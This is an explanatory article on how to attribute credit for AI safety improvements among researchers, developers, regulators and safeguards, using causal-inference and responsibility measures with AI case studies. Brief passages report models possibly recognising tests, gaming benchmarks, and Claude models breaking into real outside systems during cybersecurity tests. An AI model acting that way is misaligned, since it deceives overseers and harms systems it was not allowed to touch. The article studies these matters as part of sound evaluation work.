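# Attributing credit for AI safety improvements among many contributors

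## What it means to credit someone for a safety improvement

Attributing credit for an AI safety improvement means judging what particular people, organisations or documents did to make an AI system less harmful in use. The improvement might be fewer dangerous answers from a chatbot or fewer abusive pictures from an image generator. It is rarely the work of one contributor. Academic researchers find a weakness, the company behind the system repairs it, outside testers check the repair, and regulators, journalists or campaigners may have pushed the company to act. Several of them may later claim credit for the same improvement, and those who fund safety work or make rules about it have to decide how much of each claim to believe.

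In January 2026, Elon Musk's platform X announced measures to stop its chatbot Grok from undressing real people in photographs. By then AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, had analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found people in "minimal attire" in over half of them, as the German broadcaster DW reported. California's attorney general had opened an investigation, and several countries had blocked the chatbot or begun inquiries, according to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026). The British government claimed "vindication", the technology site TechSpot reported, while Tsimitakis (2026), in *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes*, credited European regulators with the same change. TechSpot also relayed findings that users in Britain could still get such images by rewording the request, which put the size of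 the improvement in doubt.

These accounts may all be partly right. X changed its product under all these pressures at once, and nobody can rerun that month without the pressure from Brussels, or without the AI Forensics count. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name from *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986). *Problem of causal inference* (van Buuren) illustrates it with a patient called Joyce, who lives four more years on the standard treatment and would have lived only one after a new kind of surgery. Her doctors see only the outcome of the treatment she gets.

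Medicine works around the problem by comparing many patients. DFID's *Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations* (2012), a study for what was then Britain's aid ministry, sets out what such comparisons need, including a control group and enough cases for statistics. Some AI safety work meets those conditions, since a developer can retrain a model without one ingredient and measure the difference, but a regulator's threat to one company does not meet them.

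### Four questions behind one word

People who say that X deserves credit may be answering any of these:

- Did X help at all?
- How much less improvement would there have been without X?
- What share of the improvement is X's?
- What should funders or governments support next?

Whether X helped at all is a yes-or-no question. DFID's evaluators recommend asking whether a programme "made a difference" rather than whether it "worked", because the milder wording allows that other causes were also necessary. An evaluator can often reach a confident yes, without producing a number, by checking each link between X's activity and the outcome. This procedure is called contribution analysis. Befani and Mayne write in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* that their method raises or lowers confidence that an effort had an impact but does not measure the impact.

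How much less would have happened without a contributor depends on what everyone else would have done instead. Someone can therefore have clearly helped even if their absence would have made almost no difference. If a researcher reports a flaw on Monday that another team was going to report on Tuesday, the researcher certainly helped to get it repaired, but without them the repair would have come a day later.

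Asking what share of a safety improvement someone is responsible for assumes that the improvement can be divided among its causes, as some effects can. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. A physicist can calculate one force with Newton's law and the other with Coulomb's law, then say which contributed more. The light from a household lamp can't be divided this way. In an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, which appears in *The causal pie model*, the lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a switch in the on position, a grid and a power source. It goes dark if any of them is missing, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%.

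Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they ask what proportion of a disease is due to each risk factor. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, explains that the percentages usually add up to more than 100, because the same heart attack can be attributable both to high blood pressure and to high cholesterol. Levine agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that dividing up causation among factors that act together is meaningless. Philosophers still disagree about whether one cause of a single event can contribute more than another. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) use their own joint authorship as the test case in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) defend the view that causation comes in degrees, arguing that people do reason this way and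 that it helps scientists pick out the causes worth attention. Whoever is right, a percentage share of a joint achievement reflects a rule that somebody chose. One well-known rule is the Shapley value, which averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

Past credit is an unreliable guide to what to support next. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, give the example of phenylketonuria, a disease that causes intellectual disability in people who have certain gene variants and eat a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. Nearly everyone eats such a diet and few people have the variants, so genes account for virtually all of the variation in who falls ill. Yet the practical way to prevent the disease is to change the diet, since changing the genes is impractical. A safety funder can be in the same position. Last year's decisive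 contributor may have been a company's engineering team that already has all the money it can use, while a small outside group would do much more with the next grant.

### Contributors and their claims

A *contributor* is any person, group, document or policy whose part in an outcome is at issue. In the Grok case, the candidates include AI Forensics, the California attorney general and X's engineers. The term does not imply praise, because someone may contribute out of fear of a fine or do admirable work that changes nothing.

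A contributor's *counterfactual contribution* is the actual outcome minus the outcome that would have occurred without them, given how everyone else would have responded. If a chatbot's harmful answers fell by 50 a week, and would have fallen by 30 without a certain audit, the audit's counterfactual contribution is a reduction of 20 a week. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) expresses the same idea as the value of the world minus the value of the world without the agent. Other people's responses matter a good deal in practice, because if a second auditor would have replaced the first, the outcome without the first must include the second auditor's work.

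*Overdetermination* occurs when two or more causes were each enough to produce an outcome, so removing any one of them would not change it. Suppose two laboratories send a developer the same warning on the same morning, and either warning alone would have led to the same repair. Each laboratory's counterfactual contribution is then zero, although the repair would not have happened if neither had sent the warning. Sempere makes the point with Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time.

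*Double counting* occurs when contributors' claims add up to more than the total improvement. In one of Sempere's examples, two donors each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and yields 15 units of benefit. Each can say that the project would have produced nothing without their money, so each claims all 15 units and together they claim 30. Both statements are true, but a third party makes an error by treating them as shares of one total and adding them.

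### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

Most contributors to an AI safety improvement could not have produced it alone and were not strictly indispensable, but they can still be called causes of it in a sense worked out by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. On his account, a cause can be a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the effect, even if a different set could also have produced it.

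Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines that experts blame a house fire on a short circuit. They know that the short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, and not sufficient, because the fire also required inflammable material nearby and no working sprinkler in the right spot. They mean that the short circuit, the inflammable material and the lack of a working sprinkler were together enough for a fire, and that the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. Formally, A is an INUS condition of a result P if P happens exactly when "(A and X) or Y" holds, where X stands for the other conditions needed alongside A, Y stands for all the other routes to P, and neither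 A nor X is enough by itself.

A published safety test result can contribute to a repair, but it can't fix the model by itself. Together with engineers who can change the model and managers who care about the embarrassment, it may be enough, though a lawsuit or a leak might have led to the same repair. Evaluators of aid programmes use the same idea, which they call contributory cause, and they call the sufficient set a "causal package".

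To say that A caused P on a particular occasion, Mackie also requires that A and the other conditions in its set were present and that no other sufficient set was complete. Overdetermination violates the last requirement. When two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment, Mackie thinks the ordinary concept of a cause doesn't clearly settle whether either bullet caused his death, and that people are free to adopt a rule. Lawyers have the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. Under this test, a condition counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result (*Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021), so each bullet counts. This rule seems better for judging credit, since otherwise two laboratories that each gave a developer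 reason enough to act would both get no credit.

Mackie separates this from the case of a substitute waiting in reserve. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they had refused, the head of their organisation would have sent others. Smith and Jones still caused the crime, because their actions were part of the only complete set of conditions for it that day. Similarly, a researcher who reports a flaw one day ahead of a rival is plainly a cause of the resulting improvement, but their counterfactual contribution is near zero.

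Any such verdict is relative to a background, which Mackie calls the causal field. A dose of radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Similarly, a newly published test may explain why a company's chatbot became safer in March, but not why that company acted when competitors with the same test did nothing. Two people who disagree about credit may be making different comparisons.

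The definition of an INUS condition has a known flaw that matters especially for policy documents. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London go home. Given the right surrounding conditions, the hooters count as an INUS condition for the Londoners' leaving, although both events happen because it is five o'clock. Mackie's repair, roughly, was to ask whether someone could have prevented the effect by preventing the supposed cause. Suppose a company's leaders decide to take some danger more seriously, and the company then publishes a safety policy and, a month later, tightens its safeguards. If the leaders' decision would have produced the safeguards anyway, then the policy, like the hooters, came first without causing what followed.

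### An example with three contributors

An invented case makes it possible to compare methods on the same numbers. A university group, R, publishes a test that exposes a harmful behaviour in a chatbot. A team at the developer, L, can fix it, and a government tester, G, presses the developer to do so. The *coalition value* of a set of contributors is the improvement the set would have produced without the other contributors, measured in harmful incidents avoided per month.

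| Who takes part | Harmful incidents avoided per month |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| R alone | 0 |
| G alone | 0 |
| R and G | 0 |
| L alone | 20 |
| G and L | 60 |
| R and L | 80 |
| R, G and L | 100 |

Every set of contributors without L scores zero because nobody outside the company can change the model. L alone catches a little of the problem. Adding R's test to L's work raises the score by 60, and adding G's pressure raises it by 40, but adding both raises it by only 80. Their effects overlap because a published test embarrasses the developer, which creates some of the same pressure G would apply, and official pressure makes L look harder for the flaw, so L finds some of what the test would reveal.

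Only the last row describes what actually happened. An evaluator has to estimate the other rows, as well as how many incidents there would have been if nobody had acted, because that number is the baseline for every figure in the table.

Mackie's analysis applies to results that either happen or do not, so using it here requires a target, such as "at least 60 incidents avoided". R and L together are enough to reach that target, and so are G and L. This makes R and G INUS conditions, while L is part of both sufficient sets. When all three take part, both sets are complete, and R and G are related to the result in the same way as the two bullets. L is closer to the injured wicket-keeper in another of Mackie's examples, whose injury loses the match in two ways, because he cannot bat and because his substitute drops a catch.

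If the target rises to 80, G becomes redundant, because R and L reach 80 by themselves, while G and L do not. If it rises to 100, all three are indispensable. The university could therefore truthfully say that the developer would have avoided 80 incidents a month without any government pressure, and the government could truthfully reply that the developer would not have avoided 100 without that pressure.

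## Showing that AI deployment became safer

An evaluator has to establish that harm fell before asking who reduced it. Safety research typically reduces harm through a chain of steps: someone publishes a finding, other researchers cite it, a developer adopts it, the developer's model behaves differently, and fewer people come to harm. Most of the available evidence comes from the earlier steps. People use these measurements as proxies for harm because they are easier to get, but a proxy can improve while harm stays the same.

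### From publication to harm avoided

Publications are the easiest thing to count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 generative AI papers written from January 2020 to March 2025 at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, it classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Much of the analysis divides each paper by author, so a company with two of a paper's four authors receives half the paper and half its citations. This rule prevents double counting, but it assumes that every author contributed equally, and it divides credit for writing papers rather than for making AI safer.

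Paper counts show where attention goes. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. Citations show whose work other researchers notice. Across all generative AI research, after adjustment for authorship, the companies had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations, or about 78 citations per paper. The universities had 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations, or about 22 per paper.

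A citation doesn't show that anyone used the work, since critics cite papers too, and a developer can use a method without citing it. The dataset also leaves out system cards, in which companies describe a model's tests and safeguards, and it cannot include fixes that nobody wrote up. Counting citations therefore gives a lot of credit to a famous paper that no developer uses and none to an engineer who fixes a chatbot's filter without publishing the work.

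A developer's documentation, code or staff can provide evidence that it adopted a method. But an adopted method may still have little effect on safety, and so may a company's compliance with its own safety policy. Researchers mostly test whether a model behaves differently with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), these generally treat safety as refusal to answer harmful questions, although newer work also measures whether the answer is helpful. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a benchmark that measured only refusal.

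*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and concluded that their scores reflect the testing protocol and are not intrinsic properties of a model. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same protocol both times, and even then the prompts can become outdated. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 models on old and updated prompts with the same automated judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20 lower on the updated prompts, although the model had not changed.

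The same tests show how a score can be credited to the wrong contributor. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, but only because a moderation filter in front of each model blocked every attack prompt. Users are protected either way, but the people who built the filter earned that score, and it doesn't show whether the safety training worked. Tests of the models' own behaviour are also open to doubt. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, pointed out in a March review that models' awareness of being tested may weaken the results of alignment tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the benchmarks.

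The last step, from behaviour to harm, depends on how people use the system:

harmful incidents = conversations × share with a harmful answer × share of those answers that lead to harm

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a month, 2 in every 10,000 contain a harmful answer, and one harmful answer in ten leads to harm. That makes 200 incidents a month. A fix then halves the rate of harmful answers while use triples, so the number of incidents rises to 300. The chatbot has become safer per conversation, but more people are being harmed. Without the fix there would have been 600 incidents, so it prevented 300. Anyone who claims that deployment "became safer" has to specify which of these comparisons they mean.

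Outsiders rarely have the data needed to apply the formula. Strauss and colleagues note that only the companies have the interaction logs and internal incident reports, while other researchers rely on patchy incident databases and public testing. This is probably why so many claims about safety rely only on benchmark scores.

### Capability as a rival explanation

A measure of safety may show a real improvement simply because the developer released a more capable model. Such a model misreads fewer requests and makes fewer factual mistakes, even if nobody worked on safety. Its users may be safer, but not because of the safety team's work. Greater capability can also increase harm, because a model that has fewer accidents may be more useful to someone with bad intentions.

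In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how closely safety scores followed capability among the models of that time. They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination along which the models differed most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if they are reversed.

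| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better answers about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | More equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
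| Sycophancy | Less repeating of the user's own opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. By that standard, TruthfulQA was close to being another capability test. A company could raise its score by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. Sycophancy, however, got worse as models became more capable. If a developer's new model is both more capable and less sycophantic, deliberate work on sycophancy is a better explanation for the improvement than greater capability.

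The choice of measure can matter more than the topic. Calibration, for example, means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues think the Brier score may still be fair for comparing two calibration techniques on the same model. But it is misleading for comparing different models, because the more accurate one will nearly always score better.

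These correlations can support a rough correction. Suppose a new model scores 15 points higher than its predecessor on a safety test and is 2 units higher on the capability scale, and that other models gain about 6 points per unit of capability. Then

unexplained gain = 15 − (6 × 2) = 3 points

and only those 3 points need a cause other than capability. The correction can take away too much, however. Developers who spend heavily on capability may also spend heavily on safety, in which case the 6 points per unit already include the effects of their safety work. A correlation across models cannot separate the two, and it doesn't establish why any particular model improved.

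More recent studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, find a weaker correlation between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to take unsafe actions as agents. Safety by this measure correlated at only about 0.10 (10% on the scale above) with the models' ratings on LMArena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and among the most prone to unsafe actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated but much less prone to them. This fits Ren and colleagues' tentative distinction between tests of what a model knows about ethics, where scores correlated with capability, and tests of how it tends to act, where they did not.

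A safety test can be only weakly linked to capability and still measure safety poorly. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. On one of them, R-Judge, answering "unsafe" every time earned a score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that could tell safe cases from unsafe ones. Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. R-Judge and another benchmark, AgentHarm, had seemed negatively correlated across seven models (−0.64), but the correlation disappeared with 18 (+0.02). So the old worry that safety scores really measure capability looks weaker for agents, but a developer can still pick whichever benchmark makes its latest model look safest.

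Capability might also deserve some credit further back in the chain, if researchers need powerful models to make safety discoveries at all. Leaders of AI companies have argued that they do, and critics have replied that much of the work needs no such models. A 2026 analysis put this to the test on 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model scored each one from 1 to 4 according to how far its central result depended on frontier models, the most capable of their day. It could score 477 of them:

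- 59 (12.4%) needed no experiments on AI models, for instance because they were mathematical (score 1).
- 248 (52.0%) got their result from smaller or older models (score 2).
- 157 (32.9%) gained from stronger models but could have made the main point without them (score 3).
- 13 (2.7%) could not have established their result without a frontier model (score 4).

Among the most-cited quarter of papers, the share that needed a frontier model rose to 7.3%, and the median score rose from 2 to 3. Work on evaluations and benchmarks had a median of 3, while none of the 43 theoretical papers scored above 2. The scores are approximate. In a hand check of ten papers, the human and the model agreed on five and were one level apart on the rest. The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside the companies, which probably depends most on frontier models. Still, the results give little support to a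 developer's claim that building more powerful models was *necessary* for most published safety research, and fair support to the claim that it helped. Neither claim extends to deployment, because the scores measure how researchers got their results, not whether anyone used them.

### Why Anthropic's models posed little risk in July 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Risk Report*, a long assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own systems. Part of it divides the argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, into separate claims. Among them are that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that misalignment might cause. Credit for the first, if true, would go to the limits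 of the technology, for the second to the alignment training, and for the third to the people who built the monitoring and security.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

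This attribution resembles a case of overdetermination. If the models could not have caused a catastrophe anyway, the risk would have been low even without the safeguards, so the safeguards did little to reduce it. They may still be good safeguards that would matter a great deal with a stronger model. The basis for the judgement is also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, although it did neither.

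Assurances of safety that rest on limited capabilities weaken as models improve. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research. METR again found the catastrophic risk low, but thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

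### Why "no disaster yet" credits nobody

The absence of an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that safety work is succeeding, because disasters are rare even when nobody prevents them. Suppose the chance of a disaster without safeguards is 10% a year. Three years would pass without one 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If safeguards halve the yearly chance to 5%, the figure is 86%. Three years without a disaster are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with the safeguards as without them, which should barely change anyone's mind about whether the safeguards work. Even if they do work, those years don't show which of them was responsible.

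The number of recorded incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search for them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that the company discovered a fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Better searching can therefore increase the number of recorded incidents even as models become safer, and poor searching can hide the fact that they are becoming less safe.

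Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that a classifier, an automatic filter for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. Because of the gap, Anthropic retrospectively raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who had credited the filter with the lack of attacks during those months would have been crediting a safeguard that was not fully working.

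## Comparing the world with and without one contributor

Once an evaluator knows that harm fell, the most direct way to judge a contributor is to calculate their counterfactual contribution:

contribution of one contributor = improvement with everyone − improvement with everyone else

In the invented example, the university group R, the developer's team L and the government tester G together avoid 100 harmful incidents a month. Taking each of them away in turn gives these results:

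| Contributor removed | Incidents avoided by the other two | Counterfactual contribution |
|---|---|---|
| R | 60 | 40 |
| L | 0 | 100 |
| G | 80 | 20 |
| Sum | | 160 |

The contributions add up to 160, although the three together avoided only 100 incidents. Neither R nor G could achieve anything without L, so L's 100 already includes everything they added, and the sum counts it twice.

The sum of the contributions can also be too small. Newton and Leibniz each score zero for calculus, because either would have invented it without the other, so together they seem to have contributed nothing. Sempere points out that no simple correction deals with both problems. Dividing every contribution by the number of contributors would stop two indispensable donors from both claiming the same benefit, but it would still give Newton and Leibniz zero.

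For the same reason, an evaluator can't find a group's contribution by adding up its members' contributions. Without R and G, L would have avoided 20 incidents, so R and G jointly contributed 80. Removing them one at a time gives a total of only 60, because each partly compensates when the other is missing.

### What others would have done instead

The hard part of the calculation is working out how everyone else would have responded. In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bed nets. If AMF hadn't, Britain's aid ministry would have spent $500,000 on the same nets. The ministry instead spends that money on something half as valuable, so the world gets the equivalent of $1.25 million of nets. Without AMF, the world would have got $500,000 worth, so AMF's contribution is $750,000, less than it spent.

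In another example, AMF spends $1 million, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. AMF's contribution is then $1.2 million, more than it spent. AMF does the same thing in both cases, and only the other funder's alternative plans differ.

People can be replaceable in the same way. Sempere imagines a job that produces 100 units of benefit and has seven qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Whoever gets the job has a counterfactual contribution of zero, since one of the other six would have done it. If another university had been about to publish a test as good as R's, R's contribution would fall from 40 to zero.

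Usually, though, a replacement would have taken some time to arrive. If someone else would have done the same work *m* months later, and the work is worth *b* a month, then

contribution = b × m

Suppose a developer releases a fix that prevents 100 incidents a month, and a rival would have released the same fix four months later. The developer's contribution is 400 prevented incidents, however long the fix stays in use. If the developer claimed 100 incidents a month for five years, the total would be 6,000, which is 15 times too many.

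The formula is easy to adapt to other assumptions. If the rival had an even chance of taking 4 months or 24, the average delay is 14 months and the expected contribution is 1,400 incidents. If the rival's fix would have avoided only 70 incidents a month, the contribution is 400 incidents over the first 4 months and then 30 a month for as long as the developer uses the fix. If the developer withdraws the chatbot after 2 months, the contribution is 200 incidents.

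*Leading The Parade*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares many famous scientists to the person at the head of a marching band, who seems to lead but is walking slightly ahead of people who would take the same route anyway. The essay focuses on how much later each discovery would have come without its discoverer. It offers the guess that most major discoveries would have come fairly soon, but notes that nobody seems to have checked this systematically. However, *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion on the same forum, includes the argument that a discovery can be important even if it speeds science up only a little. In AI safety, a four-month delay can mean 400 incidents, and may also hold up any work that builds on the fix.

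### Degrees of responsibility

A score of zero for both Newton and Leibniz seems to miss something, since calculus did come from them. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that gives credit to people who were not decisive but could have been. Their *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (1 + k)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the contributor decisive. The result must survive these changes as long as the contributor is still there, and fail once the contributor is taken away. If no changes can achieve that, the score is zero.

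"Responsibility and Blame" gives each contributor a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that contributor decisive. Its main example is an election with 11 voters. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is already decisive, so k = 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, a supporter becomes decisive only after five others switch sides, so k = 5 and each supporter scores 1/6. By the same rule, Newton and Leibniz each score 1/2 for inventing calculus, because each becomes decisive once the other is gone.

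Like Mackie's analysis, this one needs a result that either happens or doesn't, so applying it to R, L and G requires a target:

| Target | R | L | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60 incidents avoided | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| At least 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At least 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a target of 60, R isn't decisive, because G and L can reach 60 without it. Removing G makes R decisive, since L alone avoids only 20. This takes one change, so R scores 1/2. For a target of 80, G makes no difference whoever else takes part, so it scores zero.

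These scores are not shares of the result, because they can add up to more than 1. The six voters on the winning side of the 6–5 election each score 1, for a total of 6. The scores also don't measure how much each contributor did. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later treatment of the same measure, describes a voter who controls a large block of votes and is decisive, and a second voter with a smaller block who would become decisive if the first split their votes evenly. The second voter scores 1/2, and would score the same with one vote if the first had 1,000. An organisation that gave a little help could therefore score as high as one that did half the work.

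The score also depends on how the evaluator describes the case. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If the description covers only who threw, Chockler and Halpern give each of them 1/2. If it also covers whose rock hit the bottle, Billy scores 0. Suzy then scores 1 if the evaluator may imagine Billy's rock missing, but 1/2 if Billy is too good a shot for a miss to be a reasonable possibility. A researcher who reports a flaw the day before a rival is in Suzy's position, so two careful evaluators could give that researcher different scores.

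Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure, *degree of blame*, which depends on what people could have expected when they acted. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none knows which, the one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have zero, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Credit could work the same way. If ten teams each examine a different part of a model and only one part has a serious flaw, the team that finds it is responsible for the discovery, but a funder who wants to reward sensible effort might treat all ten alike. Neither measure settles who deserves moral praise or blame, because both leave out people's intentions and what else they could have done.

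A low degree of responsibility can be good for safety. Chockler and Halpern note that engineers can use the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. If a component scores 1/3, the system can lose any two such components and still work. An AI developer should want its safeguards to have low scores, even though low scores make each safeguard's contribution look small.

### Evidence about the missing world

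All these calculations need estimates of what would have happened in a world nobody observed. Simultaneous discovery is one source of evidence. A professor writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, studies "paper twins", articles by separate teams that report the same discovery at about the same time. Journals sometimes print them next to each other so that the teams share the credit. Such a pair is good evidence that either team was replaceable.

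When only one person or group made a discovery, it is harder to judge whether it would have happened without them. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, the sociologist Robert Merton thought that simultaneous discovery was the rule, and that somebody else would usually have made a lone discovery if the discoverer had not made it first. Competitors who give up when they see the published paper may leave no record of their work. One clue is how long the earlier work and tools needed for the discovery had been available. *Leading The Parade* gives the example of Claude Shannon's theory of information. The main earlier work, by Nyquist and Hartley, was about 20 years old, and in that time nobody else had made much progress towards Shannon's central ideas. A discovery that closely follows a new instrument or dataset was more likely to happen anyway.

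The essay also makes a weaker inference, that calculus would have arrived soon even without both Newton and Leibniz. A twin discovery shows that the work would have been done without one of its discoverers, but only a handful of people may have been able to do it. Twin discoveries may also share a source. Darwin and Wallace, who arrived at natural selection separately, had both read Thomas Malthus on population. If two AI companies introduce the same safeguard in the same month because their engineers read the same paper, either company could have been absent and the safeguard would still have appeared, but it might not have appeared without the paper.

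A rival's grant application, unfinished draft or internal schedule can also show that someone else was already working on the same thing, although plans often slip or fail. A finished product is better evidence. The blogger henryaj notes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that Anthropic was privately testing a version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A similar chatbot would therefore probably have come out soon even without ChatGPT. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so Claude is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had never existed.

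If organisations adopt a measure at different times, an evaluator can use the late adopters to estimate what would have happened to the early ones. Suppose one developer introduces a new test in January and another waits until July. Between January and June, incidents fall from 200 to 120 a month at the first developer and from 180 to 150 at the second. The estimated effect is

(200 − 120) − (180 − 150) = 50 incidents a month

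Economists call this method *difference in differences*. It assumes that, without the test, incidents at both developers would have fallen by the same amount. That assumption fails if the first developer adopted the test because it was already taking safety more seriously. The method also underestimates the test's effect if the second developer copied some of the resulting fixes. Both problems are likely in an industry with a few large companies that watch one another closely.

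### When leading scientists die

An unexpected death is one of the best available tests of how replaceable a contributor is, because its cause usually has nothing to do with their work. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) started with 10,349 elite American life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 248 had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The researchers excluded 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming and might have prepared for it, which left 112 sudden deaths.

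The 112 scientists who died had 5,267 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools. For 96% of these coauthors, Azoulay and colleagues found a similar scientist who had worked with a star who did not die. They matched the pairs on career age, past output and the history of the collaboration, then compared how many papers the two scientists in each pair published, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

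After a star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. The fall was smaller, but still clear, when Azoulay and colleagues left out papers written with the star. The overall fall became statistically significant only after three or four years, and they found no sign of recovery. Coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's lost the most, but the star's connections to the main government funder made no clear difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mostly lost a source of ideas rather than favours.

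This makes a leading scientist look hard to replace, but a later study that looked beyond the star's collaborators changes the picture. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 deaths, this time including deaths after long illnesses. It used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 small subfields in which the dead scientists had been active, and compared them with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

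After the star died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, but papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the rise among outsiders made up for the loss within five years. Many of the newcomers came from other fields, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist who was still alive.

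So whether the star was replaceable depends on whose output the evaluator measures. The former collaborators suffered a lasting loss, but the subfield carried on and moved in new directions. An evaluator who asks an AI safety researcher's close colleagues how much they would miss that person will tend to overestimate the researcher's contribution to the field.

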